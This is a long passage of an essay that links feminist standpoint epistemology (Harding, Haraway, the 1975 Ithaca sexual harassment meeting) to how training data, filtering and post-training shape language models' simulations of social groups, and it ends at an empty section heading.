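In April 1975 Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné announced a new organisation, Working Women United, in a press release titled *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (1975). The release contains one of the earliest printed uses of "sexual harassment". The following month the group held a public meeting in Ithaca, New York, where women described what had happened to them. In the transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out* (1975), Farley tells the audience that no group of women anywhere has met to discuss this before. The *New York Times* first covered the subject that August, according to Smith College, and in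 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that sexual harassment could be illegal discrimination.

The women's social location gave them experiences that most of their bosses did not have, but the experiences alone did not give them the concept. A student who had lost a job this way could have blamed one bad boss, or herself, until she heard that everyone else in the room had a similar story. The students could then ask what about women's position at work made their stories so alike.

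One class could not show how common harassment was. Measuring that would require surveying a much larger group, but the session showed what such a survey needed to ask. A survey whose closest answer to Wood's experience was "personal reasons" would have missed the problem however many women it reached.

The new understanding extended beyond the women in that room. Eleanor Holmes Norton, then New York City's human rights commissioner, worked with the campaigners and drafted a clause against harassment for employers' affirmative-action agreements, as The Nation reports. But the understanding was incomplete. In a 1978 book, Farley defined harassment as unsolicited male behaviour that "asserts a woman's sex role over her function as a worker", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Sexual harassment*. This definition captures the link to women's position at work that "personal reasons" had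 hidden, but it leaves out men whose bosses harass them.

### From weak to strong objectivity

Harding, a feminist critic of science, wants science to be more objective. She thinks the usual methods for achieving objectivity are sound within their limits but too weak.

These methods work well when researchers have different biases. If one scientist's hopes distort a result, others with different hopes are likely to get a different result when they repeat the experiment, which exposes the problem. But when all of them share an assumption, they will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Suppose ten officials had independently classified Wood's resignation as voluntary or involuntary, and all ten had written "voluntary". A statistician would have reported perfect reliability. Asking ten more officials would not have helped, because the fault was in the categories.

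Averaging many researchers' estimates reduces the errors that differ between them but not an error they all share, just as adding simulated respondents didn't remove the model's own error. The comparison with averaging helps explain why applying the same methods more carefully may not be enough, although Harding's argument isn't statistical and a bad category can't always be expressed as a number that is too high.

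Harding also considers when shared assumptions enter research. Philosophers of science have traditionally separated the context of discovery, in which researchers choose problems and form hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they test those hypotheses. Most rules of scientific method concern testing. A team could rigorously test whether women who resign for personal reasons care less about their careers without asking whether "personal reasons" is a sensible category.

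Harding therefore considers conventional objectivity too narrow in practice, because it removes only the values on which recognised experts differ. She also considers it too broad in its aim, because it is meant to remove all values, including those that improve research. She argues that values that advance democracy have tended to produce less distorted beliefs. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) goes further and calls neutrality an obstacle when distorting interests have shaped a research project from the start. For example, an official who remained neutral about the category "personal reasons" would have left it in place.

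Strong objectivity is Harding's demand that inquiry start from marginalised lives and examine the inquirers as closely as their subjects. It should start there because people who run an institution usually set its categories, which tend to suit them, so they rarely find out what is wrong with those categories. People whom the categories fit badly keep running into the problem. In *The myth of pure science*, Harding gives the example of car seats, which designers eventually made adjustable so that small drivers could see through the windscreen and reach the pedals at the same time. A tall designer could have driven a car with a fixed seat for years without noticing anything wrong.

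According to Harding, research that starts from marginalised lives takes its problems and agenda from them, but the solutions may lie elsewhere. To explain why Wood lost her income, a researcher would have to study managers, benefit rules and employment law. Anyone can do such research, and a good starting point does not guarantee a good result.

Strong objectivity also requires examining the inquirer. If sociologists explain workers' beliefs by the workers' upbringing and interests, they should explain their own beliefs the same way, including the ones they think are true. Harding calls this strong reflexivity. She is concerned more with what a whole research community takes for granted than with one scientist's quirks, which colleagues can usually detect. Shared assumptions affect which problems researchers choose, how they interpret data and when they stop collecting it. Because insiders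 have trouble noticing these assumptions, Harding thinks the examination must draw on the perspective of people the community has marginalised.

So who takes part in science affects how good the science is. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, agrees that research communities need people with different social locations and values, but argues that diversity is not enough unless institutions also counter the unfair treatment of some people as knowers. For example, a department gains very little from hiring its first woman if it ignores her questions.

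Harding rejects treating "start from marginalised lives" as one more method for reaching neutral results. She argues that the results would still reflect the assumptions of their time, and she finds it odd to pursue neutrality through political struggle. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems, since a researcher who adopted the method but kept the ideal of neutrality would do much the same work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* reports that standpoint theory and its main feminist rivals, including the empiricists who wanted to improve existing methods, have converged over time.

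### Haraway and the god trick

*Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) began as a commentary on an earlier book by Harding. Some scholars of science had argued that scientific facts are products of persuasion and power. This argument was useful to feminists against biologists who claimed that nature made women unfit for public life, but it would undermine feminists' own claims just as much. If every statement is only a move in a struggle for power, so is the statement that bosses harass women. Haraway wanted to admit that every claim to knowledge has a history and still insist on faithful accounts of a real world.

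The opposite view, that good science rises above all particular positions, was no better. Haraway calls this pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere" the god trick. One of her examples is a book celebrating a hundred years of the National Geographic Society, which includes colour pictures of the outer planets. People made these pictures from digital signals sent back by a space probe and enhanced the colours, but the book invites readers to feel they are looking at the planets directly. The trick lies in presenting the pictures, which may be quite accurate, as if no one had made any choices in producing them.

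Haraway argues that all vision comes from a particular body or instrument. She thought about this while walking her dogs, which see far fewer colours than people do but smell much more. A dog and its owner each form a partial impression of a park, and both can be right about what is there.

Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". The reasoning is that people can check and correct a claim more easily if they know who made it, with what instruments and from what position. A map that gives its date and scale is more useful than one that claims to show everything, because a traveller can tell when to distrust it. Haraway calls a knowledge claim irresponsible if no one can be called to account for it. Being accountable means saying where one is looking from and answering for what one has left out.

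Haraway calls man and white "unmarked" positions. Readers may take a woman's report on working conditions as a woman's view, but a man's report on the same subject simply as a report. Social position affects both reports equally, but the man is less likely to have to explain his.

Haraway regards relativism, the idea that all views are equally valid, as another form of the god trick, though it may look more modest. She calls it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Someone who says that Wood's account and her boss's are each true for the person who gives it has avoided investigating either, and doesn't have to say where they stand themselves.

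Haraway also opposes making a whole by "summing and subsuming parts". Partial views do not add up to a complete one by themselves, because people in different positions use different concepts. Someone has to decide whether one woman's "trouble with the boss" and another's "personal reasons" are the same thing, and that person has a position too. Haraway's alternative is partial connection, in which people learn to see together with others "without claiming to be another". This connection requires translation and argument and is never finished.

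Haraway sees good reasons to trust views from below, because people whom the powerful have overlooked are more likely to notice what an allegedly complete account leaves out. But she warns of a "serious danger" of romanticising the vision of the less powerful, or of appropriating it while claiming to see from their position. She argues that seeing from below takes skill, even for those who live there, and that subjugated people's views are as open to criticism as anyone else's. In her view, people don't have immediate knowledge even of themselves. These points count against both an academic who claims to speak as the poor would and a poor person who treats being poor as proof of a theory about poverty.

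Finally, Haraway wants researchers to treat what they study as active. This is easy to understand in the social sciences, where the people in a study can reject its categories or change their behaviour when they hear about the results. She therefore compares knowledge to a conversation between participants with unequal power, rather than to a discovery. Women at the Ithaca meeting, for example, used different terms from those the benefits authorities had used to describe Wood.

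### Where they differ

The two philosophies overlap a great deal. Harding's 1993 essay takes a sentence of Haraway's as its motto and uses the phrase "God-trick". The main difference is that Harding wants a method, and she offers a "logic of discovery" to tell researchers where to begin. Haraway has less faith in rules. She says the most promising points of view can never be known in advance, and that no doctrine guarantees faithful knowledge.

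Harding had argued that movements for social liberation did the most to improve science, but Haraway wished Harding had spent more time remembering that revolutions, social or scientific, have not always set people free. Haraway also denied that there is a single feminist standpoint, because people's positions differ in too many dimensions. Harding's later essay agrees with Haraway and insists that feminist thought has to start from many different lives.

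Haraway sets out to reclaim the metaphor of vision for feminists, while Harding, in a note, prefers the image of a journey that starts from women's lives, because talk of seeing from women's perspective causes misunderstandings. Anyone can start from women's lives, but it is less clear how a man could see through a woman's eyes. Harding's advice is more useful for planning a study, and Haraway's is more useful for judging a finished one, since a reader can ask who is answerable for it and who was able to object.

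### Do members of a group have enough in common?

Critics have accused standpoint theorists of essentialising women, that is, of treating the label "woman" as determining what women think. Some early work gave grounds for this criticism, and Wylie points to Hartsock's use of object relations theory, a psychoanalytic account of how early relationships with caregivers shape personality. If that process gives all women a similar outlook, race and class have little effect on how they see the world.

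Harding herself criticised this idea in 1986. She noticed that the outlook some feminists attributed to women was very similar to the one that advocates of a pan-African world view attributed to Africans of both sexes, so it was unlikely to come from how mothers raise girls. According to Wylie, a better explanation is relations of power that arose historically and could change. By 1993 Harding was arguing that there is no typical woman's life and that women's interests often conflict. A cleaner and the woman who employs her are an example. Harding also acknowledges that African-American and Latina writers dispute whether a poor Black or Latino man in the United States is better off than his sister in many important respects.

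This reply creates its own difficulty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standpoint requires shared experience, but focusing on what people share can hide important differences between them. If theorists instead recognise every difference, each person may end up with her own standpoint. The activists Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva answer that women have overcome such differences in environmental campaigns.

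The harassment case suggests a more limited answer, which is that a standpoint can perhaps belong to a group with a particular problem, even if there is no standpoint of women as a whole. Farley's students and Carmita Wood held different jobs and might have disagreed completely about taxes or childcare, but their experiences were similar enough for them to recognise a pattern. This fits Wylie's view that it is an open question in each case which features of social location matter.

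### If every view is partial, how can one be better?

Standpoint theorists say that no one can judge from a neutral position (the situated knowledge thesis), but also that some positions produce less distorted knowledge than others. A critic can reasonably ask who decides which knowledge is less distorted. A neutral judge would make the first claim false, while the verdict of a judge with a standpoint may only reflect that standpoint.

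The philosopher Louise Antony called this the bias paradox in 1993. *The bias paradox* explains that it arises from rejecting impartial objectivity while wanting to assert the reality of women's oppression. Helen Longino and Susan Hekman raised the same problem for standpoint theory in particular. Longino looks for objectivity in the way a diverse community criticises its members' claims, so that no one has to decide beforehand whose position is best.

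Harding replies that rejecting a universal standard does not make all claims equal. For example, the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round can't both be right. This shows that she is not a relativist, but it doesn't explain how to choose between accounts when the answer is less obvious.

Wylie provides more of an answer. People already judge accounts by whether they fit detailed local evidence, apply to other cases, hold together, agree with well-established knowledge and explain what happened. None of these tests requires a neutral judge. Wylie applies them to Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a novel by Barbara Neely who solves a murder in her employers' family. The family talk in front of her as if she were furniture. She also cleans up after them and checks her suspicions with other people who know the town's white households. Her explanation is better than the family's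 because it covers more evidence and has survived more checks. (A novel can't show that real servants know more than their employers, of course, but it does make the standard clear.)

Other replies try to remove the contradiction itself. Kristina Rolin, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that people can judge impartially by relying on beliefs that everyone involved is entitled to hold until someone gives a reason to doubt them. A court, for example, may accept a payslip as genuine until someone gives a reason to doubt it, without claiming a view from nowhere. *Bias Paradox*, a different paper with nearly the same title, distinguishes subjective from objective justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with what a person already believes, and objectively justified if that way of forming beliefs also tends to lead to the truth. Social location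 could determine subjective justification while marginalised people still did better on objective justification.

People often compare partial accounts in everyday life. If two hikers have incomplete maps and only one shows a bridge, they can walk to the river and check without needing a complete map. Comparison is harder when the tests conflict. Wylie accepts that an account can't maximise all the virtues at once, and that the right balance between depth and breadth depends on its purpose. Two groups with different purposes may therefore rank the same accounts differently, and no neutral party can settle the disagreement.

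According to Kukla (2008), standpoint theorists think that which standpoints allow the most objectivity about a given subject is at least as much an empirical question as a conceptual one. This makes the advantage thesis more modest, but also more useful, because it can prove false in a particular case.

### Does oppression help people to know things?

Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist has defended giving oppressed people automatic authority, though this is a common objection to the theory. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. She argues that men can and should produce feminist knowledge, though women have to take an active part in directing the movements that use it.

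Toole compares consciousness-raising to professional training. A doctor and a patient may read the same medical file, but the doctor can recognise high blood pressure where the patient sees only signs of panic. Similarly, someone who has learned the concept of colourism, discrimination based on skin shade, may notice that magazines put lighter-skinned Black actresses on their covers more often than darker-skinned ones. Toole concludes that people can have the knowledge a standpoint provides without belonging to a marginalised group, and that belonging to one does not guarantee it. She considers consciousness-raising both necessary and sufficient for that knowledge.

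Consciousness-raising does not seem sufficient. Believers in a conspiracy theory also meet, compare experiences and learn concepts that make them notice new "evidence". Medical training is different because doctors can learn from whether their patients recover. Consciousness-raising needs outside checks too, and Wylie's tests are good candidates. The claims of Farley's group could pass them, since women in other workplaces could confirm or deny having had similar experiences.

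Standpoint theorists have by now given several arguments for expecting better knowledge to come from marginalised lives, though Hekman complained that they gave none. Oppressed people tend to have more experience of oppression and more reason to understand it, and they often have to learn how the powerful think as well. A servant, for example, may lose her job if she misjudges her employer's mood, while the employer risks much less by misjudging hers.

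The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to have such advantages but doubts that they have them in principle. According to Vanello's *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025), Dror argues that oppression is wrong largely because of objective facts about how people are treated, which others can also learn. For example, a man can study pay records and interview women about their bosses. Dror also notes that oppression can give people motives not to see it clearly, or lead them to accept the ideas that justify it. His argument is partly meant to deny privileged people an excuse, since no one could blame them for their ignorance if they were unable to understand oppression.

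Dror's objection threatens Harding's position less than it first appears to. She already holds that anyone can start inquiry from marginalised lives and that the answers are often found elsewhere, so she needs only the tendency that Dror accepts. The objection does count against the view that experience alone settles an argument.

The history of archaeology offers some evidence for this tendency. According to Wylie, women made up more than 20 percent of new archaeologists for the first time by the late 1980s, and most of those who began to ask about gender in past societies were women. Nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, denied any affiliation with feminism. Their social location seems to have helped them ask new questions even without a feminist standpoint, which suggests that Toole and others may overstate how much depends on consciousness-raising.

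The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries that people who want to listen to a marginalised group often defer to whichever of its members are present. Those members tend to have the education and connections needed to get there, and their experiences may be quite unlike those of the group's poorest people. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* cites his distinction between elite and non-elite members of oppressed groups, and treats seeking evidence from oppressed people as different from deferring to them. Someone who seeks evidence has a reason to consult absent members too. Harding's advice to start from marginalised lives also requires more than agreeing with a representative.

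There may still be something that outsiders can't learn by study. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people have an advantage that involves emotion, which they think the debate has neglected. Vanello compares survivors of the Holocaust with historians of it. Survivors can convey what it means to have to make sense of one's own life as that of someone who suffered this wrong. Vanello argues that because the pain of doing so is part of what made the wrong so terrible, survivors' testimony contributes to understanding the wrong itself, and a historian's account could not replace it. But a historian may understand much better how the antisemitism of earlier decades helped make the Holocaust possible, so Vanello does not conclude that survivors know more overall.

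## What does training on pooled text keep and lose about who is speaking?

Haraway objected to making a whole by summing parts, which is how a language model's training text is assembled. Because that text contains people's own words, a defender of simulation can argue that a model trained on all of it has learned how each group speaks. Whether it has depends on what happens to the words between the writer and the simulated answer. A blind shopkeeper in Nigeria, for example, might find that her bank's app doesn't work with her screen reader. Her complaint can influence a simulated respondent only if she puts it online, the developers' filters keep it, the model connects it to people like her, and later training doesn't suppress it.

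### Who writes the text

About 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet, according to the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). The share is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. It is 79 percent among men and 74 percent among women, and 82 percent in cities and 63 percent in the countryside. People who are offline may still appear in training text, for instance in news interviews, but someone else has then decided what to ask them and what to write down.

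Most people online write little. Pew Research Center found that, among American adults on Twitter, the most active quarter wrote 97 percent of the tweets in the summer of 2021. According to DESIblitz, the British regulator Ofcom found that 49 percent of adults post, comment or share on social media, down from 61 percent in an earlier survey. Unlike a survey, which is meant to count each person once, a collection of web text represents people in proportion to how much they write, and it omits anyone who reads but never posts.

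Some countries also contribute far more than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that 51 percent of the pages in C4, a widely used collection of English web pages from April 2019, came from servers in the United States. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers, but its servers supplied only 0.03 percent as many pages as American servers. Many Nigerian websites may use foreign servers, but that probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent website, where some of the text is machine-translated.

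### What filters remove

Raw web text is full of spam and duplicates, so developers filter it. One of C4's filters deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list, which included "sex", was compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Only about 31 percent of the deleted pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

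The filter removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These figures are uncertain because the software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers check C4 texts that the software had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in 23 percent of those the software had classified with the most confidence. Some of the texts without these features were lists of search terms that included rappers' names.

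C4 is now old, but newer filters seem to have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English, though they used the same software to sort the texts by dialect. By the software's count, African American English made up at most 0.18 percent of documents in any of the 12 collections they studied.

Many filters score pages by how closely they resemble text that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites to see whose pages they removed. One trained on Wikipedia favoured pages by sopranos and composers over those by wedding planners and dental assistants. A filter meant to keep only English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern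 Europe. Some pages that scored badly on such filters mixed English with another language.

Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages, although the researchers had expected them to favour the more polished pages of organisations. Filtering therefore doesn't simply replace ordinary people with institutions. The shopkeeper's complaint would still be at a disadvantage if it was short and switched between English and Hausa. It isn't known how the leading commercial models' filters would treat it, because their developers don't publish the training data.

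### How text loses its author

If the complaint gets through, it usually arrives without information about who wrote it. The training text is then a mixture:

p(text) = Σ p(*g*) × p(text | author in *g*), summed over all groups,

where p(*g*) is the share of texts that group *g* writes and p(text | author in *g*) is how likely a member of that group is to write a given text. The model learns from the total on the left, which many different combinations on the right could produce. Suppose half of all texts about a new law support it. Two groups that write equally much might both be evenly divided, or 90 percent of one might support the law and 10 percent of the other. To tell these cases apart, the model needs clues in the text about who wrote it.

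A persona prompt such as "answer as a blind person" supplies a clue, but the words "blind person" appear both in texts by blind people and in texts about them. Suppose that blind people write 2 percent of all texts and mention their blindness in 5 percent of those, while other people mention blind people in 1 percent of theirs. Suppose also that 70 percent of the texts in the first group express the view that bad design causes blind people more trouble than the lack of sight itself, and that 20 percent of those in the second group attribute this view to blind people. In 10,000 texts, these invented rates give the following numbers.

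| | By blind people | By others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Texts with the label | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| Texts with the label and the view | 7 | 19.6 | 26.6 |

Blind people wrote about 9 percent of the texts with the label (10/108). A model that has learned exactly how often the view appears in those texts would express it about 25 percent of the time (26.6/108), although 70 percent of the blind writers hold it. Collecting ten times as much text of the same kind would leave the 25 percent unchanged, because every count in the table would also be multiplied by ten. Even if blind people wrote 10 percent of all texts, the figure would rise only to 38 percent.

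Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that this feature of training text makes models given a persona prompt likely to misportray groups. The mechanism is sound, but its strength depends on the prompt, because a model uses the whole prompt, not just the label. Suppose blind people write "As a blind person, I" in 4 percent of their texts and other people, such as novelists, write it in 0.02 percent of theirs. Blind people then wrote 80 percent of the texts with that phrase, and at the same rates as before, the view would appear in about 60 percent of those texts. Having a text predictor continue a first-person statement, as Argyle and colleagues did, should therefore work better than giving it a description of a group.

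First-person statements are also biased, because people who write "as a blind person" are usually writing about blindness. When blind people write about football, they usually have no reason to mention that they are blind, so those posts help the model learn what football fans think, but not what blind people think about football.

### Does the training objective cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy, the quantity developers minimise when they train a model to predict text, rewards the model for producing the likelier text and so erases differences within groups. If that were right, more text and better clues would not help much.

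Cross-entropy measures how improbable the model considered the text that people actually wrote. If p(*x*) is the share of writers who continue a text with *x*, and q(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*, the average loss is

−Σ p(*x*) log q(*x*), summed over all continuations.

Suppose that after the same opening, 70 percent of writers support a policy and 30 percent oppose it. A model that gives "support" a probability of 70 percent has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). At 50 percent the loss is 0.69, and at 99 percent it is 1.39. A model certain of the majority view would have an infinite loss, because some writers disagreed. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' proportions, however many continuations are possible.

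A perfectly trained model would therefore express minority views as often as they appear in the training text, even when it lacks context about the writer. Told only that the writer is a woman, it would produce texts like Black women's and texts like white women's in the proportions in which each follows that description in the training text. Those proportions may not match the population, as in the example of blind people, but the answers would still vary.

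Real models fall short of the ideal, especially for groups with few texts, where a model may use patterns it learned from larger groups. Training on pooled text could therefore cause some of the flattening. Wang and colleagues found that answers from four models varied less than people's, but all four had received further training as assistants. To find out which stage of training is responsible, researchers need to compare these assistants with their base models, the text predictors that developers turned into assistants.

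### What post-training removes

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed one model through each stage. The test used 10,000 answers from 12 countries in the World Values Survey, and persona prompts describing each person's age, religion and general values. The table compares the spread (standard deviation) of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers, where 1 means they match.

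| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Relative spread | Answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example answers | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Preference-trained version, trained further on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Training on example answers halved the spread of the model's answers and barely improved its accuracy. The base model's spread was too wide, and a wide spread is not good in itself, since random mistakes also widen it. Even so, the base model's overall distributions were closer to people's than those of any other model in the study.

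The example-answer stage normally uses cross-entropy too. This objective preserves variety in web text, but it also reproduces the uniformity of a collection of model answers, which is good evidence that the loss of variety comes largely from the training data. Ziaei's work with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, fits this explanation. Training it to imitate people's real survey answers reduced its relative spread only from 0.73 to 0.68, whereas training it to prefer one answer over another reduced it to 0.62.

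*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied versions of Olmo 3, a small model whose developers publish the results of every training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Training on reasoning examples from only two other models removed 62 percent of the base model's variety. Further training on examples from a wider range of sources reduced the loss to 38 percent, but preference training then removed another 23 points. A version that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent.

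Some of this loss is desirable, because post-training teaches models to stop giving wrong answers. On one set of programming tasks, the loss of variety among correct answers was only 38 percent of the loss among all answers. This reason doesn't justify losing variety in opinions, because a minority opinion isn't wrong in the way that faulty code is. Yet on prompts about contested values, the version trained on two models' reasoning lost 78 percent of its variety. The loss may also be hard to notice. In creative writing, the post-trained models told much more similar stories than the base model did, but used more varied wording.

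Post-training doesn't explain all of the missing variety. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared ten open models with people who had picked the colour they associated with a word such as "chalk" from 88 options. Each person answered twice, so the researchers could distinguish a population whose members really differ from one in which everyone wavers between the same few colours. Models trained on human or AI preferences mostly showed no more difference between simulated individuals than their counterparts without that training, and none of the ten came close to people. In a second task, about which animals or politicians are most alike, only a few models came close, all of them without preference training. Adding unrelated text to the prompt increased variety more than adding a persona did.

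### Playing a respondent and estimating a group

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training makes models worse at playing respondents without making them worse at describing groups. The study tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 of Pew's economics questions. In one test, the models answered as individual participants, and in the other they estimated what percentage of a group would choose each option.

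Errors here run from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. When playing participants, the base version of Qwen3-14B had an average error of 0.26 and the post-trained version 0.46. When the post-trained version estimated percentages instead, its error was only 0.21. Much of what it had learned about opinion was evidently still there, but did not show in its role-played answers. Asking for percentages also worked well for Amin and colleagues. (The base model's 0.26 is no triumph either, since assuming that every option is equally popular gives 0.27.)

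The two kinds of model also made opposite errors about groups. The base models shrank differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Missing authorship could explain the base models' error, because a model with few clues about who wrote a text will tend to predict something close to the overall average. The exaggeration must come mainly from post-training, at least in these models. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant playing a Republican is a character playing another character, in line with the proposal by Marks and colleagues, but they accept that post-training may simply make all output more uniform. Developers don't release base versions of the leading models, so outsiders can't check whether the same holds for them.

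### Can sampling bring the variety back?

The last step is to draw an answer from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "support" 60 percent and "oppose" 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, it answers in those proportions. At 0.5, "support" rises to 69 percent, and at 0 the model gives that answer every time. A low temperature therefore makes a group's answers more uniform, as does asking only for the most likely answer.

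Raising the temperature undoes only this last kind of flattening. If post-training has turned a 60–40 split into 98–2, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives 98–2. Restoring the 60–40 split would take a temperature of nearly 10, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote nonsense at 1.4. A temperature near 10 would also turn every real 98 percent consensus into a 60 percent majority. When Ziaei raised the survey-trained model's temperature from 0 to 1, fewer than 4 percent of its answers changed, and its relative spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

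That model matched the most answers in Ziaei's study, but its answers for Nigerians had only 11 percent of the spread found among real Nigerians, compared with 70 to 87 percent for the Western countries. Combining its output with that of a model without such training raised the figure for Nigeria only to 36 percent. If nearly every simulated Nigerian gives the same answer, the shopkeeper's complaint is unlikely to appear even if it was in the training text.

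### Which clues to authorship survive?

Pooling preserves testimony best when the speaker's identity and experience appear in the same text, as in "I am blind and I can't use my bank's app." The transcript of the 1975 meeting in Ithaca is another example, because the women describe in the first person what their bosses did.

A group's ideas can also survive in other people's words. Most texts about sexual harassment today are by people who had no part in the Ithaca campaign, and a model can learn the concept from any of them. In the example of blind people, if outsiders attributed the view to them in 60 percent of labelled texts instead of 20, the label would yield 61 percent instead of 25. Pooled text therefore preserves a group's understanding best once the group has convinced everyone else. It is least reliable for ideas that a group has only begun to work out, which are the ones standpoint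 theorists most want researchers to find. (Whether reproducing a group's statements amounts to having its perspective is a further question.)

Names are useful clues to who is speaking because they often appear next to the text a person wrote. Wang and colleagues found that prompting a model with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man" generally brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Names can't help a model simulate blind people, since no name indicates blindness.

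Dialect can reveal a writer's background without any label, but people imitate it. Deas and colleagues had judges assess texts from C4. The judges found features of African American English in some of them, and thought 51 percent of those were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of the texts they doubted looked machine-written, and some of the others were companies' social media posts. About 12 percent of the C4 texts that software classified as African American English shared passages with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how someone would answer a survey.

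Developers could also deliberately restore the link to the author by placing each person's self-description before their other writing during training. The model would then learn what such people write as well as what others write about them. Wang and colleagues exempt this kind of training from their argument. Lucy and colleagues' collection includes 2.6 million websites by individuals, more than three quarters of whom mention a social role, such as teacher or mother. But people seldom state their race or gender on such pages, so the training would cover some groups much better than others. It would also make writers easier to identify, and a customer who has complained about her bank may not want the complaint connected to her.

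## Do models answer as members of a group or as outsiders imagine them?

If most texts that mention blind people are by sighted people, a model told to answer as a blind person might sound like a sighted person imagining blindness. Misportrayal means answering as outsiders imagine a group rather than as its members answer. To test for it, Wang and colleagues collected answers from members of 16 groups and from outsiders pretending to be members, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more.

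The paper draws on Harding and Wylie to test part of standpoint theory experimentally. If social location affects what people come to know, members and outsiders should answer some questions differently, and a model that learned mainly from outsiders should make outsiders' mistakes. The experiment can't test whether groups achieve a standpoint by reflecting together, because its participants answered an online survey alone.

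### How the experiment worked

The 16 groups were defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, age or disability, and included Asian people, white men, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each group, the researchers recruited 100 members and 100 outsiders in the United States, or 3,200 participants in all, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They also told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models) to speak from the perspective of a group member, and collected 100 answers per question from each model.

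People and models answered questions in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others were about political subjects, such as immigration and gun regulation, which the researchers chose because identity made the most difference to answers about them in an existing survey. People and models also did annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic or rewriting a complaint in a positive way.

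The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Before comparing the texts, they deleted words that named the group, so that a phrase such as "as a woman" couldn't decide the result. For each of a model's answers, they then found the closest answer by a member and the closest by an outsider. They counted it as misportrayal if the outsiders' answers were closer on average. They also used five other measures, some of which counted shared words, while others compared answers sorted into five categories, for instance from conservative to liberal.

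### Which groups did the models misportray?

Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per question. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members'. A dash means the study did not report a consistent effect.

| Group | What life is like | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
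| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Generation Z | – | 27 of 48 |
| Women | – | 26 of 48 |

If the models' answers had been equally close to group members' own answers and to outsiders' ideas of them, chance would have produced only about one such result in 40. But the 23 results out of 24 aren't all independent, because all six measures used the same answers.

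GPT-4 gave an example of misportrayal when it was answering about immigration as a person with impaired vision. Its answer included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person with opinions about immigration has little reason to bring this up. The category also included colour-blind people, who can see crowds.

White people's place at the top of the table is surprising, since standpoint theorists mostly worry about outsiders speaking for people with less power. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely remark on being white because they see it as the norm, so texts that mention whiteness are often written by people who aren't white. This fits Haraway's description of white as an "unmarked" position. By contrast, non-binary people and people with impaired vision are in the table because other people discuss them so much.

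Black people are not in the table, although members' and outsiders' answers differed more clearly for them than for many other groups. One possible reason for their absence is that Black Americans have written a great deal about being Black. Whether models misportray a group therefore seems to depend more on who writes about the group than on how much power the group has.

The harm of misrepresenting a group may still depend on how much power the group has. A company that misunderstands its white customers will probably hear about it from white employees. Disabled people have had less opportunity to correct mistakes about them. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who don't get around the way blind people do. Carers of autistic people have pushed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma.

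The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal. Members and outsiders answered them very similarly, so there was little for a model to get wrong. This is weak evidence for using models in place of human raters, because the tasks were only three messages to judge and three complaints to rewrite.

### What else could explain the resemblance?

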